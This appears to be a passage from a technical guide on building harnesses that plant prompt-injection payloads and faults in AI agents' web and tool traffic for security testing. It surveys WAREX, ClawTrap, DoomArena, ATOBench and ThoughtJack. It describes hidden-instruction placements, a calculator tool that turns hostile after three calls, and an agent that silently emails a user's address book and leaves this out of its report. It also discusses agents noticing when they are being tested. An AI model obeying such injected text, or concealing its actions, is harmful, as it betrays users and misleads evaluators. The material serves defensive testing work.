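Kara and colleagues describe three ways to route an agent's traffic to the proxy. For agents written in Python, the tester puts the proxy's address in environment variables, which are settings that a program reads from its operating system. For agents that drive a browser through the automation library Playwright, the tester puts the address in Playwright's launch settings. The most general method is a firewall rule that redirects all web traffic on a Linux machine, including traffic from containers (isolated environments that package a program with its files). This rule also captures web traffic from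 every other program on the machine, and the researchers did not use it in their experiments.

### What the WAREX experiment found

Kara and colleagues ran three existing benchmarks, each with an agent built for it. WebArena supplied 660 tasks on self-hosted sites, REAL supplied 112 on replicas of popular sites, and WebVoyager supplied 643 on 15 live sites. The main experiment used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, under seven conditions:

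- no proxy;
- a proxy that injected no faults;
- a network error, with a ten-second delay and an error page;
- a server error;
- a delay in loading JavaScript, the code that makes a page's buttons and menus work;
- the network error again, with a prompt advising the agent to refresh the page;
- the server error again, with the same advice.

The table gives the share of tasks the agents completed in five of these conditions.

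| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy without faults | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, with advice | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, with advice | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

The fault-free proxy tests whether a proxy disrupts an agent by itself. Kara and colleagues report that it lengthened tasks by about 10% on average but did not reduce task success. The drops in the table are therefore due to the faults. Under network errors, the average WebArena run shrank from 12.6 steps to 3.2 because agents declared the task impossible and stopped.

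Advice to refresh the page helped more in some tests than in others. On REAL, the network-error scores with and without the advice differ by about one task out of 112, too little to show that the advice did harm. The effect under server errors on WebVoyager is uncertain because the paper reports a gain of 0.25% in its text but a rise from 30% to 41% in its table. GPT-4o scored low even without faults, so all these results are a poor guide to current agents.

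The same proxy fault can affect two agents differently. JavaScript delays of more than five seconds noticeably hurt the performance of the agents that used Playwright, whereas the WebVoyager agent, which used Selenium instead, performed worse only with delays of more than 30 seconds. A run record should therefore name the browser automation software as well as the length of the delay.

WAREX can deliver attacks as well as faults. In a separate test on REAL, the proxy added a pop-up with a false prize offer and a button that led to an unrelated site. GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 of the 112 tasks, GPT-OSS 20B in 110 and Qwen2.5-VL in 97. All three models date from 2025 or earlier. The pop-up was a working part of the page, so the runs continued after the click. In one shopping task, the agent then searched for a laptop on the fake site, behavior that a harness stopping at the first click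 would not have recorded.

### Requests and responses in ClawTrap

*Framework for Real-World OpenClaw Security Evaluation* (Zhao and Cui, 2026) describes ClawTrap, a system for testing the widely used open-source agent OpenClaw. ClawTrap puts the proxy on a different machine from the agent. The agent runs on a cloud server, while the rules, prepared pages and logs stay on the researcher's computer. A script changes the server's proxy settings and restarts the agent, and a private tunnel then carries the agent's web requests to that computer.

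On the request path, ClawTrap first looks for suspicious requests, such as attempts to contact the internal address where a cloud provider publishes details about the machine, and reports them to a logging server. If the requested site is on a list of sites to fake, ClawTrap then returns a prepared page, and the request never reaches the internet.

Other requests go to the real site. ClawTrap rewrites the site's response, sends it back through the tunnel and stores a trace of the run. Prepared pages are easier to reproduce than rewritten ones, because a second team also needs a copy of the site's original response to reproduce a rewritten page.

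### Stand-in tools

A harness can also take the place of the agent's tools. In MiDojo, which Red Hat released in August 2026, every intercepted tool has a stand-in that handles each call separately. It can forward the call to the real tool, add a payload to the result, capture what the agent tried to do, or combine these. For the library agent, a tester could forward the page request, add the hidden line to the real page, and capture any email before it leaves. The agent would then read the library's real opening hours but could not send the user's address book to anyone.

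*MiDojo*, by Pandraju, Maniloff and colleagues, describes a mixture of real and staged calls as "swiss-cheese" interception. The stand-ins take a form the agent expects, either an MCP server or an extension for the software that runs the agent. The tester can back them with anything from in-memory data to sandboxed containers, which also supply evidence of what the agent did. The design covers three levels of attacker access: a malicious prompt, a poisoned data source and a hijacked tool response.

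A stand-in for a tool receives the tool's name and arguments directly, without having to decrypt them, and can change the tool's description as well as its output. It misses actions that don't go through the tool. For example, a coding agent with command-line access can download a page without calling the page-fetching tool. Red Hat stresses that the agent doesn't change, but the tester still has to connect it to the stand-ins and make sure that none of the original tools remain available.

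thoughtgate's *ThoughtJack*, a testing tool whose version 0.6.0 dates from April 2026, works in a similar position in its "traffic mode". It runs real MCP servers and also supports two other protocols, A2A, which connects agents to one another, and AG-UI, which connects them to user interfaces. Because the agent exchanges real messages with these servers, the test includes the scaffold's handling of malformed data, floods of notifications and tool descriptions that change during a run. An attack on the model's reasoning alone would not exercise that code.

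### Wrappers around an environment

Many research environments for agents share two functions, usually called `reset()` and `step()`. The first starts a task, and the second carries out the agent's action and returns the next observation. *DoomArena* (Boisvert, Bansal et al., 2025) wraps these functions in an "attack gateway", which inserts the payload before the observation reaches the agent. It provides gateways for BrowserGym, a collection of web tasks, and τ-bench, in which agents serve simulated airline and retail customers. It also sketches one for the desktop environment OSWorld that can plant payloads in the user's files.

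A wrapper can reach parts of a test that never cross a network. In τ-bench, the gateway could make the simulated customer, the product catalogue, or both malicious at once. Attacks through the catalogue alone succeeded against GPT-4o in 34.8% of retail tasks. The rate was 70.8% with both sources malicious, counting only trials in which the conditions for both attacks arose. The paper also compares attacks on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, where a malicious user had a 2.7% success rate on airline tasks and a malicious catalogue had a 39.1% success rate on retail tasks. The agent designs differed as well as the tasks, so the attacker's position may explain only part of the gap. Both models date from 2024.

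The main drawback of wrappers is that each environment needs its own. Kara and colleagues object that DoomArena's gateways depend on particular automation software and so don't suit many popular benchmarks, including WebVoyager. Boisvert and colleagues had made a similar complaint about AgentDojo, which supports only tasks built inside its own environment. WAREX avoids both restrictions for websites, but it cannot falsify a simulated customer's messages unless they cross the network.

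### Inserting text into the context

In direct insertion, the tester bypasses the website and the tool by writing the payload into the conversation as though a tool had returned it, and then calls the model. thoughtgate offers this as ThoughtJack's "context mode", which contacts the model provider directly and supplies the tools itself for up to 20 turns by default. This mode does not run the agent's own scaffold, although the documentation presents it as a test of "agent-level reasoning". Resistance to attack also depends on the scaffold, so a context-mode result applies to the model and cannot replace a test of the agent.

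*Breaking Agent Backbones* (2025) reduces the test to a single model call. It defines a "threat snapshot" as the agent's state at one moment together with a description of the attack. If Cₜ is the full context the model would receive at time t, the tester adds an attack a to produce

Cₜ → Cₜᵖ(a),

sends the altered context to the model and scores the reply. Snapshots are cheap enough to cover many kinds of application. However, a snapshot assumes that the agent would have reached that moment and leaves out everything it would do next. *AgentDyn* (2026) makes the same criticism of InjecAgent and another benchmark, Agent Security Bench.

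A tester can insert text into the context without replacing the agent's scaffold by intercepting the calls between the scaffold and the model. Many agents already send these calls through a router, a service that gives access to several model providers at one address. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that the router handles every prompt, model response and tool result as readable text, and that the agent cannot check whether a response is the provider's original. The paper treats this as a security problem, but a tester can put a harness in the same position by giving the agent the harness's address instead of the provider's. The harness can then read the contents of a local file once the scaffold has put them into a prompt. It cannot confirm that an email was sent, only that the model output a call to send it.

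### Traffic that escapes the harness

Setting a proxy through environment variables or browser settings works only for programs that use those settings. mitmproxy's *Proxy Modes* warns that some programs, commonly Android apps, bypass the system's proxy settings. An agent that bypasses the proxy reads the original page without the payload, so it appears to have resisted the attack. mitmproxy has other modes that don't depend on the agent's proxy settings. "Local capture" takes traffic from chosen programs on the same machine, WireGuard mode brings in traffic from another device through a private network, and "transparent" mode redirects connections at the network level.

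These modes also miss some traffic. On Linux, local capture misses containers unless they share the host machine's network, which is a serious limit because testers often run agents in containers. In "reverse" mode, where the proxy stands in for the website, a link containing the site's full address takes the agent straight to the real site. The tester should check the proxy's connection log before the first run and block every other route to the internet, so that traffic that bypasses the proxy fails visibly instead of producing a false pass.

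Interception can also fail when a program pins certificates, meaning that it accepts only those it already knows and refuses the proxy's certificate even when the machine trusts it. mitmproxy's *About Certificates* suggests either modifying the program or exempting the site from interception. A modified program is no longer quite the agent that its owner will deploy. If the site is exempt, the harness can't insert a payload into its traffic or keep a readable record of it. Some services also require a certificate from the client, so the tester must give the proxy a copy of the agent's own. Replacing the tool that makes the connection may be simpler for both pinning and client certificates.

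A proxy also cannot change files that the agent reads from its own disk, or messages that it exchanges through the operating system with an MCP server on the same machine. ThoughtJack uses this kind of local connection by default. For a file, the tester can plant the payload before the run, replace the file-reading tool or use a wrapper such as DoomArena's for OSWorld. For a local server, the natural choice is to replace it with a stand-in.

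Some network traffic does not use HTTP, the protocol that carries web pages. mitmproxy's *Protocols* lists support for WebSocket (which keeps a connection open for live updates), ordinary DNS lookups of site addresses, and other traffic as raw data. mitmproxy cannot yet replay any of these. It also fails to detect connections that start unencrypted and later switch to encryption, as some email connections do. For an agent that reads mail this way, a stand-in mail tool would work better than a web proxy.

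Finally, the agent may notice the interception. When ClawTrap replaced a news site's homepage, GPT-5.4 suspected that a proxy had rewritten it, while GPT-5-mini summarised the false page as real. Zhao and Cui call their work a proof of concept and give no rates, so this contrast is based only on individual examples. They count the suspicion as good behaviour because they assume an attacker who controls the network. In a test of poisoned web pages, the same suspicion would be a flaw in the test, because outside the laboratory the page's own author would have written the payload and there would be no proxy to detect.

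Names can also reveal a test to the agent. mcpbait, a small tool that offers agents fake credentials, lets the tester disguise its server's name, since an agent that reads "mcpbait" in its own configuration "has been tipped off". Even when the connection is hidden from the software, the model can still notice an implausible page. Testers should search the model's messages for remarks about proxies or tests and report those runs separately.

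### Simulation against interception

Simulation is useful because the builders set the starting state and can inspect the final one. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* describes another advantage of AgentDojo, which is that it also gives the agent the attacker's goal as a normal user task. If the agent can't complete that task, its failure to do so under attack is weak evidence of resistance. A live service rarely allows this check because the attacker's goal may involve real money or other people's data.

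Simulations are becoming easier to build. *ToolHazard* (2026) uses a language model to plan simulated tools, write working code for them and inspect the result. This weakens the objection that simulation requires rebuilding the agent's environment by hand, although the system does not cover browser agents. The simulated tools also may not behave like the originals.

Supporters of interception argue that details missing from a simulation can decide whether an attack works. *LivePI* (2026) points out that a simulation can record an unsafe attempt to send an email without modelling the account's contacts, its permissions or the actual delivery. The study instead ran OpenClaw on a live server with real test accounts and a cryptocurrency wallet holding a limited balance. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) similarly objects that environments in which a language model makes up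 the tool results cannot reproduce every effect on the outside world.

*GitInject* (Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between simulated and live attacks on agents that automatically review code on GitHub, a site where developers share and edit software. Each live run created a temporary project, carried out the attack through GitHub's real systems and checked the outcome there. Of the 69 attack routes tested, 14 worked in live runs. The study then gave the same 69 routes to three simulators.

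| Simulator | Working attacks it caught | Working attacks it missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 10 | 8 |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 14 | 0 |

Some misses occurred because a simulated command line returned nothing when the agent followed a payload and looked for a stored credential that was present on GitHub's real machine. False alarms arose because the simulation did not enforce the restrictions that stopped the attack in practice. InjecAgent and ToolEmu, which uses a language model to generate tool results, each agreed with the live result on 79.7% of routes, more than AgentDojo's 73.9%. They reached that score by predicting every time that the attack would fail, so overall agreement is a misleading way to judge a simulator.

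None of the three simulators was designed for GitHub's systems, and one that included the missing details would come closer to the live result. The gap is therefore specific to this setting and may be smaller for an agent whose tools are easy to imitate. Isbarov and colleagues don't conclude that simulation is useless.

The study also suggests that some live tests can be repeated. Isbarov and colleagues ran each scenario five times, and on GitHub all five runs had the same outcome. Five runs are too few to rule out a rare success, and the consistency depended on using a fresh project for every run. A tester can create one on GitHub but not on somebody else's news site or shop. There, the tester must use either a saved copy, which will go out of date, or the live page, which may change before the next run.

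## Rules that select and change responses

Once a harness can reach an agent's traffic, the tester has to specify what the harness should change. Editing each response by hand works for one run, but a second team would have to guess at the edits. A declarative rule, such as "Add the hidden line to the opening-hours page, on the first visit only", records the change in a format the harness can read, without the code that carries it out.

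Writing the rule in a file makes a test easier to repeat. Other people can read the rule and check it against the published description of the test. A version history records changes to the rule, for example if the March test changed the response only on the first visit and the May test changed it on every visit. Another team can run the same file. Their agent may still behave differently, but not because the attack was different, if both harnesses interpret the file in the same way.

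### Selector, transform and dose

In ATOBench, the test of agents that search websites for security holes, Chen and colleagues define a rule exactly. At step t the agent takes an action aₜ, such as a page request, and the server returns the native response oₜ. The rule has three parts:

- The selector q equals 1 if the response is eligible for change, and 0 if not.
- The transform g turns the native response into a changed one.
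- The dose d equals 1 if the harness should change this particular eligible response, and 0 if not.

Let kₜ be the number of eligible responses so far, including the current one. The visible response, which is what the agent receives, is

g(aₜ, oₜ) if q(aₜ, oₜ) = 1 and d(kₜ) = 1, and oₜ otherwise.

The rule uses only the request, the native response and the count, not the model's name or its written reasoning. If two agents send the same requests to servers in the same state, they receive the same responses, so the rule does not cause any difference in what they do next. The harness applies the transform after the server has carried out the request. In ATOBench, the transform never alters the request, the server's data or the security hole.

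ATOBench's basket rule shows how the parts work together. The target is Juice Shop, an online shop that OWASP made insecure on purpose, where a logged-in customer can read another customer's basket. The agent has a login token for customer A, and the selector matches when the agent uses that token to read customer B's existing basket. The transform keeps the success status and the data layout, but changes the owner to A and empties the product list. The dose covers the first two eligible reads.

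| Request with A's token | Eligible | k | Dose | What the agent sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's basket | Yes | 1 | 1 | An empty basket owned by A |
| A's own basket | No | 1 | Not needed | A's real basket |
| B's basket | Yes | 2 | 1 | An empty basket owned by A |
| B's basket | Yes | 3 | 0 | B's real basket |

The first two reads falsely suggest that the shop ignores the basket number and returns the customer's own basket, so the vulnerability appears not to exist. The third read contradicts them and gives the agent the proof it needs. The response to a read of A's own basket is unaltered and does not count toward the dose.

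The dose therefore affects which behaviour the test rewards. Under the basket rule, an agent can succeed by trying the same request a third time. ATOBench's rule for SQL injection, an attack that inserts database commands into a form, changes every eligible response, so repeating an eligible request doesn't help and the agent has to find the evidence another way.

The amount of false evidence also depends on the agent. An agent that reads B's basket once sees one changed response, and a more persistent agent sees two. ATOBench logs a running count of the changes. A second team needs this count because it can't tell how many changed responses the agent received just from knowing that the rule was on.

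### The same parts in real formats

WAREX, Kara and colleagues' proxy tool for putting faults into web traffic, gives testers the widest choice of when to apply a fault. The tester selects pages by an exact web address or a pattern that matches several, then chooses which visits to a matching page the proxy changes. The following examples show each choice with k set to 2 and six visits.

| Dose | Condition on visit n | Visits changed |
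|---|---|---|
| The kth visit only | n = k | 2 |
| The first k visits | n ≤ k | 1, 2 |
| Every kth visit | n is a multiple of k | 2, 4, 6 |
| Random visits | Drawn during the run | Unknown in advance |

The choice of dose decides whether the agent can recover from a fault. Kara and colleagues expect an agent that meets an error page to refresh it, as a person would. Refreshing counts as another visit to the same address, so it brings back the real page if the dose covers only the first visit, and another error if the dose covers them all.

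IPI-proxy, from a different team than ATOBench, puts the rule in a single YAML file, a plain-text list of names and values. Chen and colleagues divide the file into four blocks. The target block holds an address pattern, such as one that matches all the documentation pages on a company's site. The injection block sets the payload, how the proxy wraps it and where on the page it goes. The rotation block sets the order of the payloads and an optional limit on how many the proxy injects per session. The verification block is part of the outcome check. The rest of the selector is in the program's code, which requires the response to be a web page with a suitable status code.

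The session limit sets a different kind of dose from the basket rule because it covers all matching pages together. With a limit of ten, an agent that first opens ten irrelevant pages on the site will use up the dose before it reaches the relevant one.

### A tool that turns hostile

Oleg Mukhinin published the Open Agent Threat Format (OATF) in March 2026. It describes attacks on agents that communicate through MCP, A2A or AG-UI, and ThoughtJack runs these attacks. OATF divides an attack into phases. For a simulated tool server, a phase lists the tools with their descriptions and responses. A trigger ends the phase after a set number of matching events or a set time. The selector is the condition attached to an event or a response, the transform is the content of the new phase, and the trigger's event count sets the dose.

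ThoughtJack's documentation traces a "rug pull" by a calculator tool, call by call:

1. The agent calls the calculator and receives a harmless answer. The count is one of three.
2. A second call gets the same answer.
3. The third call also gets a harmless answer, but it completes the count and the phase ends.
4. The server notifies the agent that its list of tools has changed.
5. The agent requests the list again and receives the attacker's version.
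6. The next call to the calculator returns a payload, one byte at a time.

The calculator returns true responses for the first three calls and false ones once n > 3, the opposite order from the basket rule. A test that calls each tool once would pass this calculator as safe.

The phrase "after three calls" is easy to misread. In the calculator example, the fourth call is the first to receive a payload. In another demonstration, thoughtgate describes a tool that returns realistic network measurements twice and becomes malicious on the third call. A tester who reimplements either attack from a one-line summary could easily start it one call too early or too late, so that an agent making exactly three calls is attacked when it should not be, or the reverse.

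Another version of the calculator attack puts the payload only in the new tool description. An agent that ignores the notification and keeps its old tool list never receives the payload, so the test would record a pass even though the agent was never exposed to the attack.

### Kinds of transform

Transforms fall into four kinds, according to how much of the native response survives.

| Kind | What the agent still receives | Example |
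|---|---|---|
| Replacement | None of the native response | ClawTrap returns a forged news page |
| Insertion | All of it, plus new material | IPI-proxy adds a hidden instruction to a real page |
| Field substitution | All of it except the chosen fields | ATOBench changes a basket's owner and contents |
| Fault | An error, or the real content too late | WAREX delays the scripts that make buttons work |

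ClawTrap has a separate mode for each of the first three. Its insertion mode is a borderline case because it places a pop-up over the real page. An agent that reads the page's code still receives all the original text, but one that works from screenshots may see only the pop-up, which makes the insertion more like a replacement. ATOBench's false login rejection is also hard to classify. It belongs with the replacements, although it looks like a fault, because the server is working and returns a well-formed but false answer. The distinction matters because an agent can sensibly respond to a fault by refreshing, but it needs to check a false answer against other evidence.

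Field substitution needs the most care because the changed field has to agree with everything around it. In Juice Shop, a successful login returns a token that wrongly includes the customer's password hash, a scrambled form of the password. One ATOBench rule removes the hash from the first such token. This change would invalidate the token's digital signature, so the harness signs the altered token again. Chen and colleagues confirmed that four protected requests still worked with it. Without a valid signature, the agent would have faced a broken login as well as missing evidence, and the test could not have separated the two effects.

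### Payload, wrapping and position

IPI-proxy splits an insertion into three choices that the tester sets independently. The payload comes from a library of 820 attack texts, which its developers collected from six published benchmarks and cleared of duplicates. There are three wrappings: a comment in the page's code, a block that styling makes invisible, and an ordinary-looking paragraph of prose. The wrapped text can go in any of six positions: in the page's header data, at the top of the body, within the text, in the sidebar, in the footer or inside a script comment. That gives

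820 × 3 × 6 = 14,760

combinations. Ten repeats of each would take 147,600 runs for a single agent, so testers will usually have to choose a sample. The separation still helps with a small sample. If an attack succeeds from a paragraph and fails from a comment, with the same payload in the same position, the wrapping is the likely cause once repeated runs have ruled out chance.

Some combinations are effectively duplicates. When a page has no sidebar, IPI-proxy uses the footer instead, so "sidebar" and "footer" produce identical pages and at most 820 × 3 × 5 = 12,300 combinations remain. A tester who missed this might conclude that the agent was equally vulnerable in both positions after testing only one. The log should therefore include both the position specified in the file and the one the proxy used. One choice can also make another redundant. For example, a browser never displays a script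 comment, so making the text inside it invisible does not hide it any further.

Some combinations cannot work against a particular agent. A comment in a page's code reaches an agent that reads the code but not one that works from screenshots. The payloads also come from benchmarks with different tools, so an instruction to transfer money is a poor test of an agent that cannot make payments. The tester can filter the library by attack type, source benchmark and severity, but none of these filters guarantees that a payload suits the agent.

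By default, the prose wrapping puts the payload into a fixed template that resembles an editorial note. Chen and colleagues chose this default for reproducibility, because the same payload always produces the same paragraph. A tester can instead have Claude write a more natural paragraph around the exact payload, but that paragraph may differ from run to run. If one agent then resists and another does not, the second may have received a more persuasive paragraph.

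A test that uses only the fixed template may understate the risk, because a real attacker can tailor the prose to the page. A reasonable compromise is to have the model write the paragraphs once, save them with the rule file and give every agent the same saved text. The IPI-proxy paper describes the tool's design but reports no attack success rates, so how much the wrapping matters is still unknown.

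### Order, conflicts and unmatched traffic

When two rules apply to the same response, their order can change the result. Suppose rule g₁ adds the hidden line to every page of the library's site, and rule g₂ replaces the opening-hours page with an error message. If o is the original opening-hours page, applying g₁ first gives g₂(g₁(o)), an error message without the hidden line, while applying g₂ first gives g₁(g₂(o)), an error message that contains it. A rule file that doesn't specify the order therefore describes two different tests.

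Existing tools resolve conflicts between rules in different ways. In ClawTrap, a prepared page takes priority over rewriting, because there is no native response to rewrite. OATF's software library checks conditional responses from top to bottom and returns the first match. A broad condition can therefore block a narrower one below it, and reordering the entries can change the attack. An entry without a condition is the default, used only when no conditional entry matches, wherever it appears in the list.

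Conflicts can also affect the count. If a replacement overrides an insertion on the first visit, the tester must decide whether that visit uses up the insertion's dose. ATOBench's formula counts every response that matches the selector, even if the harness doesn't change it. OATF's library counts only events that meet all the trigger's conditions. A trigger can name a single tool, which excludes calls to other tools.

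The interception point affects what happens to traffic that matches no rule. A proxy can pass on the native response, as ATOBench does, but a stand-in tool server may not have one. If no OATF entry matches and the file has no default, the library returns nothing, and the calling program must determine what the agent receives. An empty answer may look like a fault, so a rule file for a simulated tool should always include a default.

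A rule can also match too much. If the tester gives no address pattern, IPI-proxy matches every web address, so leaving out one line can turn a test of the opening-hours page into an attack on every page the agent opens.

### Variation that a rule file can hide

The same rule file can produce different attacks, most obviously when a setting is random. WAREX can pick visits at random, and IPI-proxy can choose the payload or the wrapping at random. Random choice helps cover many cases, but the log must then record either each choice or the seed (the starting number from which the software derives its random choices). Recording each choice is safer because the same seed can give different choices if the agent makes its requests in a different order.

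IPI-proxy can also change which payload a page receives without any random setting. In its sequential mode, each matching response gets the next payload in the list. If one agent opens the opening-hours page and then the events page, and another opens them in reverse order, they receive the same two payloads on opposite pages. Comparing how they treated the opening-hours page would then be misleading because each agent faced a different attack there. Assigning a fixed payload to each page avoids this.

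Time is another hidden input. An OATF trigger can combine an event count with a time limit, and the library checks the time first. If the trigger is three calls or thirty seconds, a fast agent reaches the hostile phase after three calls, while a slow one may reach it after one. In ThoughtJack's context mode, which sends text directly to the model, conversations finish within seconds, so the program acts as if an hour had already passed. The same trigger would then fire on the first call, so the same file would produce a different attack in this mode.

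OATF files are self-contained, and version 0.1 of the format reserves a field for model-written content but does not yet define its meaning. ThoughtJack adds features that make the files less self-contained. It can fetch a response from an outside web address or program, and it can insert a new random identifier each time. When a test uses these features, the file alone no longer determines the attack, so a second team also needs the responses that the harness sent.

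A typing error can disable an attack without stopping the run. If a payload refers to a value that the harness never captured, OATF's library fills the gap with empty text and issues a warning. A malformed search pattern counts as a failure to match, so unless an earlier check catches it, the harness will never apply the rule. Both errors make the agent look more resistant than it is. It is safer for a security test to treat such warnings as errors and stop.

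A tool's documentation can differ from the software's behaviour. thoughtgate's introduction to ThoughtJack 0.6.0 says each phase merges with the one before it and overrides only what changes, but in version 0.4.0 of the OATF library, a new phase's settings replace the old ones entirely. If a file's second phase lists only the altered calculator, the agent keeps its other tools only if the phases merge. ThoughtJack's architecture notes refer to version 0.3 of the library, so the only sure way to know which behaviour applies is to pin the version and test it.

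### When the agent suspects tampering

A rule can work exactly as written and still produce a response that shows signs of tampering. In one of Zhao and Cui's two demonstrations with ClawTrap, a forged news page replaced the BBC's homepage, but its title was about the oil market. GPT-5-mini summarised the page and repeated the title as genuine, while GPT-5.4 questioned the page and proposed reading the BBC's news feed instead.

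In the other demonstration, the agent visited Google's real homepage with a fake security warning on top. GPT-5.4, GLM-5 and Qwen3.5-397B flagged the warning as not belonging to the page and suggested causes such as a browser extension or a proxy. GPT-5-nano listed the page's title, language and scripts without raising any concern.

Zhao and Cui conclude that stronger models reason better about where a page came from. The examples fit that view but are too few to establish it. The forgery may also have been easy to spot, since a general news homepage is unlikely to have a title about oil. A more careful forgery might have fooled GPT-5.4. GPT-5-nano's answer is also ambiguous, because it neither alerted the user nor obeyed the warning.

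In a test of hidden text on web pages, an agent that stops because it suspects a proxy has not shown that it would resist the text itself. Discarding the runs in which the agent suspects tampering doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an attack succeeds in 20 of 100 runs, and in 30 of the others the agent remarks on tampering. The success rate is 20% over all runs and 20/70, or about 29%, without those 30. If the agent had noticed nothing, the attack might have succeeded in none of the 30 or in all of them, so the overall rate could be anywhere from 20% to 50% even if the other 70 runs stayed the same. The tester should report the number of runs in which the agent remarked on tampering along with the overall rate. Agents may also suspect tampering without mentioning it, so the true range could be wider.

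If the tester controls a copy of the site, they can test where the suspicion comes from by putting the payload in the page itself, without a proxy. If the remarks about tampering disappear, the interception probably caused them. If they continue, the page or the payload itself is probably implausible.

The dose can also raise suspicion. Under the basket rule, the same request gets one answer twice and then a different one, which is unusual for a shop. ATOBench does this deliberately because it tests how agents handle conflicting evidence. In a test of hidden instructions, a payload that disappears on the second visit might distract the agent needlessly.

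Some agents are told from the start that they may be deceived. ATOBench's prompt calls the exercise a benchmark, mentions "deception experiments" and warns that material from the target may be deliberately misleading, but it does not reveal which response the harness will change or how. The agents receive the same prompt with the rule on and off, so the comparison is fair. But the results come from agents that have been warned, and an agent without this warning might trust false responses more readily.

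### Checking the rules themselves

A faulty rule can make an agent appear to behave well or badly, so the rule needs its own tests before any agent runs. The easiest test is to check the file. OATF's library checks each document against 50 rules and reports all errors and warnings. It then converts the different permitted ways of writing an attack into one standard form, which makes two files easier to compare. The library passes 442 test cases covering how it reads and evaluates files. These checks can't detect a correctly written address pattern that points to the wrong page.

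A replay test can. The tester feeds stored requests and responses through the rule, with no agent involved, and compares the output with the expected result. Chen and colleagues required their rules to pass such tests before entering the experiment. For the basket rule, the checks covered these cases:

- A's token reads B's basket three times. The first two responses change and the third is native.
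- A's token reads A's own basket, which stays native.
- B's token reads A's basket, which also stays native.
- A request without a login stays native.

The last three cases are as important as the first. If the rule also changed A's own basket, the agent would lose the unaltered example it needs for comparison, and the test would be harder than described.

Stored examples cover only the cases that the tester thought of. To check other cases, the harness can fingerprint both the native and visible versions of every response during the real runs. When no rule has matched, the two fingerprints should be identical, and any difference means that the harness changed something it shouldn't have. ATOBench logs both fingerprints with the name of the rule that matched. However, fingerprints of the page's content cannot detect any delay that the proxy may add.

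Chen and colleagues also checked that an agent could pass each test. Every rule had to leave the agent at least one way to find true evidence or contradict the false response. For the SQL injection rule, they sent the attack in a different character encoding. The selector looked only for particular text in the raw request, so it did not match, but the server decoded the request and the attack succeeded. This showed that the vulnerability was still there and that an honest response was possible.

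No model proved the hole while that rule was active. Without the check, the tester could not have known whether the rule had made the task impossible. But the check shows only that someone who already knows the route can use it. A few attempts by human testers, also limited to 40 tool calls, would help to show whether an agent could reasonably find the route within that limit.

To test a rule with phases, the tester can replace the model with a program that gives fixed replies. thoughtgate tests ThoughtJack this way with two common agent frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. The program makes the same calls every time, so an unexpected response indicates a problem in the rule, the harness or the framework, not the model. A smaller test in ThoughtJack's code checks only the count. With a limit of three, the first two calls must leave the phase unchanged and the third must end it. A tester who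 changes the limit to four should also change the test, then confirm that the old rule fails it.

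## Recording what the agent saw and did

Only a record made during the run shows what a rule did and how the agent responded, because tests run beforehand can only establish what the rule should do. A useful record separates what the environment returned, what the agent received, what the agent did and what it said it did.

### Four records of one run

Suppose the harness hides a request for the user's address book on the library's page. The agent emails the address book to a stranger, then answers the question about Saturday.

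| Record | In this run | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| What the world returned | The library's real page, with no hidden line | The tester can't tell whether the line came from the harness or the site |
| What the agent received | The page with the hidden line | If the line never arrives in another run, the agent seems to have resisted it |
| What the agent did | Fetched the page and sent the email | The attack looks like a normal answer to a normal question |
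| What the agent said it did | Gave Saturday's hours and didn't mention the email | The tester can't tell whether the user had any warning |

Under ATOBench's basket rule, an agent might receive the false, empty basket and report that the shop keeps baskets private. A tester who had only the native response would conclude that the agent misread clear proof of a security hole, while one who had only the visible response would conclude that the agent was right. A tester needs both records to see that the report is wrong because the harness gave the agent false evidence.

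Chen and colleagues also keep the agent's report separate from the evidence for it. An agent gets credit only if it obtained the proof, reported the finding, and left a trace that supports the report. The language models that judged the reports were told not to treat a statement in a report as evidence that it was true. In the test that removed a password hash from a login token, 45 of the 75 agents that received the altered response still obtained the proof, and 44 of those reported it with a supporting trace. The other agent didn't report the proof, so from its report alone it would have seemed not to have found the vulnerability.

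A missing record can make it impossible to justify any verdict. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, gives an invented example in which a firm says that a person approves every email its agent sends outside the firm. That claim is too vague to check, so Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments sent in March, each of which needed a person's approval beforehand. Three separate systems hold the evidence: the agent's log, a server that issues permissions, and the mail gateway that delivers the messages. For one email, the gateway recorded a delivery but the server had no matching permission, which contradicts the narrower claim if the server's log is complete. For another, the server's log for that hour was lost, so the verdict is "undecidable".

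Zhao's rules are stricter for a claim that every action complied than for a claim that one did not. One well-documented violation disproves the claim that every email complied, even if other records are missing, but supporting that claim requires evidence about every email it covers. Likewise, only a complete record of a security test can show that the agent did nothing harmful.

### The fields of a usable trace

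| Field | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Full context before each model call | What text did the model have when it chose its next step? |
| Tool definitions | Which tools could the agent use, and had any description changed? |
| Tool names and arguments | What did the agent try to do, and to whom? |
| Results and errors | Did the action work, and did the agent know? |
| Retries | Did the agent decide to try again, or did the scaffold repeat the call by itself? |
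| Matched rule | Which rule, if any, applied to this response? |
| Dose count | How many changed responses had the agent received by then? |
| Hashes of the native and visible responses | Did the harness alter this response at all? |
| Reason for stopping | Did the agent finish, or did it hit a limit? |

Logs can easily omit an action's arguments. Zhao notes that the seven minimum audit log fields in a draft internet standard for agent identity include the requested action but not details such as the recipient. A tester needs those details to recognise a hijacked run.

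Recording the full context is necessary because the model may not receive everything that the harness passes on. *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola et al., 2026) describes a run in which the agent's first command printed so much text that the model received only part of it. A payload in the missing part would have reached the scaffold but not the model. The proxy's log would have shown a delivered attack, and the tester would have wrongly credited the agent with resisting it.

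*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) introduces TRACE, a framework that runs the open-source scaffold Pi with an added logging extension. The extension saves the context assembled before each model call, the exact request to the model provider, all tool definitions and calls, and any changes to files in the agent's workspace. It also tracks each stored memory about the user, from its selection to its insertion in the context. Every run starts in a new process with an empty temporary workspace, and TRACE stops Pi from loading instruction files or extensions that happen to be on the researcher's machine.

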